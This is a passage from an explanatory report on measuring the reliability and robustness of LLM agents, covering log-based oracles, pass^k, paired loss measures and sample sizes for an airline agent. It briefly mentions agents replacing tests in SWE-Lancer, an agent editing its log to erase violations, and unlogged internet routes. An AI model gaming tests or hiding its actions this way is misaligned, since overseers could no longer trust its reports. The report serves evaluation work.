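One extra field is enough to check the airline's reading and refund rules, without a full log. The environment uses this field to store the current state of the four-state automaton for these rules. The agent passes if the database is correct and the field contains "Unread" or "Clear". The table compares two runs in which the customer wants to cancel reservation R17.

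| | Agent reads the reservation first | Agent reads the reservation too late |
|---|---|---|
| Order of actions | Read R17, cancel R17, refund $240 | Cancel R17, read R17, refund $240 |
| Final database | R17 canceled, $240 refunded | R17 canceled, $240 refunded |
| Extra field | Clear | Broken |
| Verdict on the database alone | Pass | Pass |
| Verdict on database and field | Pass | Fail |

The reply is correct, but someone still has to write the rules. Suppose a stranger who knows the reservation number asks for the cancellation. The agent reads R17, cancels it and refunds the card without checking the stranger's identity. The extra field still contains "Clear", because neither rule mentions identity. Someone reading a full log could see that the check is missing, but only if they thought to look for it.

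Even with a long list of rules, someone still has to decide which ones an agent must never break and which are merely advice. AgentPex extracted 104 rules for one airline run, 68 about the agent's output and 36 about the order of its steps. The extraction can also introduce errors. When Sharma and colleagues checked ten extracted rules by hand, nine were accurate and one lacked a condition.

The log must also be complete, and the agent must not be able to edit it, because it could then erase its violations, much as agents in SWE-Lancer could replace the tests. The log should contain the environment's record of each tool call, not the agent's summary of what it did. If the agent reaches the internet through an unlogged route, checking the history variable is no better than checking the original database.

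Even a complete log may be hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues log the state, the observations and the actions of both the agent and the user at every step, which provides the evidence for all six conditions, but they still needed a language model to apply the conditions. A program can compare the word "gold" in a transfer summary with the membership field in the customer's record, but recognizing every misleading description of a refund is much harder to program.

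Evaluators cannot use the log of a single run to check a requirement that compares runs, such as equal treatment of customers who write formal and informal English.

### The cost and error of judging steps

If nobody can write the rule as a program, a person or a language model has to read the steps. Price is not the main obstacle to using a model, since AgentPex checked each run with about nine calls to a small model, which together took 139 seconds and cost about two cents. At that price, checking the 10,140 runs that each model completed in Thinkingbox would cost about $190 per model.

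Errors are a bigger problem. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. A neutral step is reasonable but makes little progress, such as a search that finds nothing useful. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also counts as incorrect until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Two experts labeled each run separately and agreed on 89.1 percent of the steps before settling their differences.

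They then asked 20 language models to assign the same labels. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched the experts on 81.6 percent of steps, but it correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any, in only 65.8 percent of runs. The models often approved bad steps and had particular trouble with neutral ones.

Accuracy per step can also be misleading. In successful τ²-bench runs, experts labeled 89.3 percent of steps correct, 2.6 percent neutral and 8.0 percent incorrect. A judge that approved every step would be right 89.3 percent of the time on these runs but find no errors. These runs averaged 12.6 steps, so they contained about one incorrect step each on average, though one mistake can account for several incorrect steps in the same run. This supports the finding that runs that end with a correct database often contain faults.

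Judging fewer steps might reduce cost and error. Cuadron and colleagues found that only 14 to 18 percent of steps changed the environment, for example by canceling a booking. They compared the number of these steps in each run with the number in a reference solution. On the airline tasks, each extra or missing step of this kind lowered the odds of success by 87 to 96 percent, depending on the model. Each extra or missing step of another kind, such as a lookup, lowered the odds by only 4 to 19 percent.

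Success in this analysis depended mainly on the final database, which lookups do not change. An agent that skips an identity check and then makes the right cancellation still counts as successful, so the analysis cannot show how much the check matters, or any other step that leaves the database unchanged. A better use of the result is to examine each cancellation or refund together with everything that should have come before it. The judge can ignore a harmless extra lookup but must flag a missing identity check.

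### Which tasks become easier to judge

End-state checks make the oracle problem tractable for tasks such as moving a passenger to a particular free seat. Such a task changes a record, the rules allow only one or a few correct results, and a log of tool calls can show any forbidden shortcut. Most remaining errors are wrong targets or missing rules. Reviewers can look for these by solving the tasks themselves and examining tasks that every capable agent fails or that an agent passes by doing nothing.

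For a cancellation with a refund, the checks reduce the problem. A program can verify the booking, the amount and the order of the tool calls, but it cannot reliably decide whether the customer agreed to lose part of the fare or whether the agent explained the refund truthfully. A person or a language model still has to judge the messages about these points, but not the whole run.

For other tasks, checking outcomes only moves the oracle problem to an earlier step. If the airline wants its agent to settle complaints fairly, someone has to decide what a fair settlement is before a program can compare the agent's result with it, and that decision was already the hard part of judging the run. Testing an agent with unrestricted internet access is similarly difficult, because a tester cannot list in advance every system the agent might affect.

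## Which number states robustness, and how many runs it takes

Once an oracle has judged every run, the tester has to summarize the verdicts. Let pᵢ(δ) be the probability that the agent succeeds on task i under perturbation δ, and pᵢ(0) the same probability with nothing changed. Four statistics are common:

- Average success is the mean of pᵢ(δ) over all tasks and perturbations.
- The ratio divides this average by the mean of pᵢ(0).
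- pass^k is the mean of pᵢ(δ)ᵏ, the probability that k independent runs all succeed.
- The worst case is the success rate under the most harmful perturbation.

To see how the measures differ, suppose that four agents attempt the same 100 airline tasks under three conditions: unchanged, with a reworded request, and with a reservation lookup that fails once. Agent A has an 80 percent chance of solving each task in every condition. Agent B always solves the same 80 tasks and never solves the other 20, regardless of condition. Agent C always solves the same 80 tasks when they are unchanged, but under either perturbation it fails 20 of those and solves the 20 it had failed before. Agent D always solves all 100 tasks when they are unchanged or reworded, but only 60 when the lookup fails.

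| Agent | Average success | Ratio | pass^4 | Worst case | Average loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| C | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

All four agents have the same average success. None of the four statistics distinguishes B from C, so the table has a fifth column.

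### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because customer service requires agents to succeed consistently. Agent A's pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. Agent B's is 0.80, because it solves the same 80 tasks every time.

To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 4, it is 70/210, or 0.33. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks.

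This estimator is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions of the test approaches the true value. The simpler method of raising the observed success rate to the power of k overestimates the true value on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, attribute this to the shape of the power function, which magnifies overestimates more than underestimates. For a task with a success probability of 0.8, ten runs and k = 4, the simpler method gives 0.47 on average instead of 0.41.

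Comparing pass^k with average success shows whether failures concentrate on particular tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of runs on τ-bench's retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25 percent. If every task had had the same 61 percent chance, pass^8 would have been 2 percent, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time. Failures are easier for a company to manage when they concentrate on particular tasks, because it can, for example, send those requests to its staff. But each customer experiences only one run, so average success is the better estimate of how many customers get what they need.

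pass^k measures robustness to a particular change only if the runs include that change. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, compared three runs in an unchanged computer environment with a set in which two of the three runs had cosmetic changes. pass^3 fell from 0.61 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.45 to 0.42 for GPT-5, while Kimi 2.5 stayed at 0.36.

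### Losses that gains conceal

Agent C's ratio is 1, although 20 requests that used to work now fail. A paired measure compares each task with itself. For each task, the loss is max(0, pᵢ(0) − pᵢ(δ)) and the gain is max(0, pᵢ(δ) − pᵢ(0)). Averaged over tasks, agent C's loss and gain are both 0.20. They cancel out in the ratio, which depends on them only through their difference.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found such cancellation in real models. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words before exam questions and measured instability, which is the average loss plus the average gain. On one test, Grok 4.20's overall accuracy changed by 0.1 percentage points, but its instability was 5.4 points, and the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 21 points on average. Different models lost accuracy on different questions, so testers cannot use one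 list of fragile questions for all models. The experiment covered single answers rather than agents.

Paired measures need many runs per task, because chance differences can be mistaken for losses and gains. If a task's true success rate is 50% in both conditions and the tester runs it 20 times in each, the observed rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise from runs without the pseudo-words and subtracted it.

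Counting changed answers is a poor substitute for measuring losses, because some changes replace one wrong answer with another. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two models each changed their answers on about 19.5 percent of questions, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report a net count, the number of tasks that became reliable minus the number that stopped being reliable. This has the same weakness as the ratio, since gains cancel losses. The net count for agent C is zero, so a tester should report both counts.

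The ratio can also favor weak agents. On the APEX-Agents tasks in *AgentPerturb*, Kimi-K3's score fell from 40 to 39, a ratio of 0.98, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 85.5 to 80.6, a ratio of 0.94. Kimi-K3 looks more robust by this ratio, even though GPT-5.6 Sol scored about twice as high on the changed tasks.

### The most harmful perturbation

The template for whole runs requires success under each permitted perturbation, so the matching statistic is the worst case. Of the four statistics, only the worst case shows how badly a failed lookup affects agent D.

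The worst-case success rate is easy to underestimate. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 90 percent under each of ten perturbations, and the tester runs each one 20 times. The lowest of the ten observed rates will be about 79 percent on average, because the tester has picked the unluckiest result. The tester can avoid this by identifying the worst perturbation in one set of runs and measuring its success rate in a new set. The result still covers only the perturbations tested, whereas a certified bound covers every change within its limits.

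### Twelve measures for fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues consider any single metric insufficient. They draw on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which they measure with twelve metrics in total.

The four measures of **consistency** include outcome consistency, which is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A would score about 0.36 with many runs, and agent B would score 1. Another measure, resource consistency, falls as cost, time and the number of calls vary more between runs.

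The other two compare the agent's paths. One uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how similar the frequencies of different actions are in two runs. The other counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the airline agent takes its usual six actions in two runs but swaps the reading and the cancellation in one of them. The frequencies are identical, so the first similarity is 1. The sequences differ by two edits, so the second is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. Neither measure takes into account which order is correct.

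**Robustness** is the average of three ratios, for tool faults, changes to the environment and paraphrased instructions. Each has the form

R = min(Acc_changed / Acc_unchanged, 1),

where Acc is the share of successful runs. The upper limit of 1 prevents an agent from earning extra credit for doing better after a change, but the formula still allows losses and gains to cancel out, as they do for agent C.

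**Predictability** is whether the agent can tell when it has failed. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether, for example, tasks rated 80 succeed 80 percent of the time, and discrimination measures whether successful runs get higher ratings than failed ones. The Brier score combines both.

**Safety** combines how often an agent breaks a constraint with how serious the violations are:

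1 − Pr(violation) × average severity of violations.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety and treat it as a hard constraint, because an average can hide rare disasters, such as an agent that is safe 99 percent of the time but causes catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent. However, their safety score is also an average, and this agent would score 0.99, so an airline would still need a separate limit on serious violations.

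The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 26 τ-bench airline tasks, after excluding 24 faulty ones, and 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. Each model attempted every task five times. GPT-4o also wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users.

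Over these 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents chose similar actions in repeated runs but varied their order. Calibration improved clearly in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

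Most models scored close to the maximum for tool faults and environment changes, but their sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely. The faults may have been too mild to separate the models. The test software injected a fault into 20 percent of tool calls but, according to the published pseudocode, automatically retried each faulted call up to three times. These retries would remove about 90 percent of the faults, leaving the agent to handle a failure in about 2 percent of calls.

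The finding of slow progress also depends on the definition of reliability. The overall score penalizes an agent for reaching the same correct result by different paths, which an outcome-based definition allows. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want variety, as in brainstorming, and suggest leaving out path similarity then.

They admit several other limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and had a language model judge safety. Their choice of measures and weights was subjective. They also set the randomness in word choice to zero where possible, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

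### How many runs support a claim

If an agent's true failure probability is q, it completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that q is below 1 percent, the tester needs enough flawless runs that an agent with q = 0.01 would have at most a 5 percent chance of completing them all:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299.

For other small limits, the number of runs needed with no failures is roughly 3 divided by the limit. If the tester decides in advance to allow one failure, the number for a 1% limit rises to 473.

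Suppose the 1 percent limit applies to a run of 50 independent steps. Each step's failure rate h must then satisfy (1 − h)⁵⁰ ≥ 0.99, so h can be at most about 0.02 percent. Confirming such a low rate takes about 14,900 steps without failure, as many as in 300 complete runs. Testing steps separately therefore saves no steps, and it adds the assumption that they fail independently. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* against multiplying the reliabilities of separate components without evidence of such independence.

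A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails an average of once in 1,000 runs has a failure rate one-tenth of the 1 percent limit, but it has only a 74 percent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. A test that allows up to four failures in 1,000 runs gives at least as strong evidence that the failure rate is below the limit, and this agent would pass it more than 99 percent of the time.

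Detecting a small difference between two agents also takes many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that a tester needs nine runs per agent for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and 15 for a 95 percent chance, assuming a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points in each agent's score from run to run.

### Why more runs do not replace more tasks

Repeating a benchmark makes its average score more precise, but an airline wants to know about requests that are not in the benchmark. Suppose the tester draws M tasks at random and runs each one N times. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the average success rate is

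v/M + u/(M × N).

Here v is the variance of the success probability p across tasks, and u is the average of p(1 − p), the randomness within a task. More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

In their simulated example, 20 tasks had success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 20 runs per task, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as if they came from 400 different tasks gave 2.5 points, which is far too small. Running 400 different tasks once each would have given a standard error of about 2.5 points, while unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would still leave about 6.5.

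The mistake is especially dangerous when a test finds no failures. Suppose an agent always fails on 5 percent of customer requests and always succeeds on the rest. A test of 20 random requests has a 36 percent chance of including none that the agent fails on. In that case, a tester who ran each request 15 times would see 300 successes and could conclude that the failure rate is below 1 percent. With 300 different random requests, the chance of seeing no failures is less than one in a million.

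The tester still needs repeated runs to estimate pass^k, the loss on each task, or how the hazard changes during a task. For a claim about customers in general, the tester should use as many different requests as possible, even if each runs only once per condition.

### A complete statement for the airline agent

According to Pan and colleagues, a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. For the airline agent, a complete robustness statement could read as follows:

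*For requests to cancel bookings with at least two passengers, this version of the agent completes an acceptable run within 50 steps with a probability of at least 95 percent, and causes serious harm with a probability of at most 1 percent. Both limits hold under each of the seven listed conditions, with 95 percent confidence.*

The table gives the details and marks the value judgments. The numbers are illustrative.

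| Part | Content | Value judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations | No change; reworded request; missing reservation number; suggestion to cancel for one passenger, then withdrawn; confirmed decision to cancel for one passenger; lookup that fails once; lookup that keeps failing | Yes: which problems the agent should handle |
| Horizon | 50 steps; an unfinished run counts as a failure | Yes: how long a customer should have to wait |
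| Acceptable set | Correct end state for the condition, identity check and reading before cancellation, refund where the customer is entitled to one, truthful messages; a refusal or transfer only where the rules call for it | Yes: what good service requires |
| Serious harm | Canceling the wrong booking, refunding the wrong amount or giving a stranger access | Yes: which failures are worst |
| Oracle | A program checks the database and the log of tool calls; a language model judges the messages; people review all failures and a random sample of passes | Partly: its error rate is measurable, but people must decide what counts as misleading |
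| Statistic | Share of acceptable runs and share of harmful runs in each condition; the worst condition decides | Yes: whether good results in one condition may offset bad ones in another |
| Threshold | At least 95 percent acceptable, at most 1 percent harmful | Yes: how much failure is tolerable |
| Confidence | 95 percent | Yes: how much risk of approving a bad agent is tolerable |
| Evidence | 1,000 requests drawn at random from recent records, each run once per condition; at most 38 failures and 4 harmful runs per condition | No, once the airline has chosen the limits, the confidence and the number of requests |

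The test takes 7,000 runs. It needs no statistical correction for checking several conditions, because the agent must pass all of them. If the agent's true failure rate exceeds the limit for any condition, it has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that condition, and so at most a 5 percent chance of passing overall.

The list of perturbations has to be specific. Gupta summarizes the strength of a perturbation by adding up the weights for the kinds of change applied, with a total of 0.3 at the heaviest level. This total is convenient for plotting results, but another tester could not reconstruct the changes from it.

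The limits also depend on the share of harmful runs the oracle detects. If it detects 80 percent, a limit of 1 percent on detected harm allows an actual rate of 1.25 percent. The human review of passed runs can be used to estimate how many harmful runs the oracle misses.

A robustness statement averages over customers, so it can be correct even if the agent serves some of them worse than others. If 2 percent of requests involve flights with a partner airline, the agent could fail on every one of them and still meet the 95 percent limit. An airline that finds this unacceptable has to set a separate limit for these customers and test enough of their requests.

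The statement applies only to the version and conditions tested. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to the model, prompt, tools or rules and retesting whatever it affects. For example, if the airline makes more fares refundable, some of the target databases become wrong, and the tester has to correct them before rerunning the agent.
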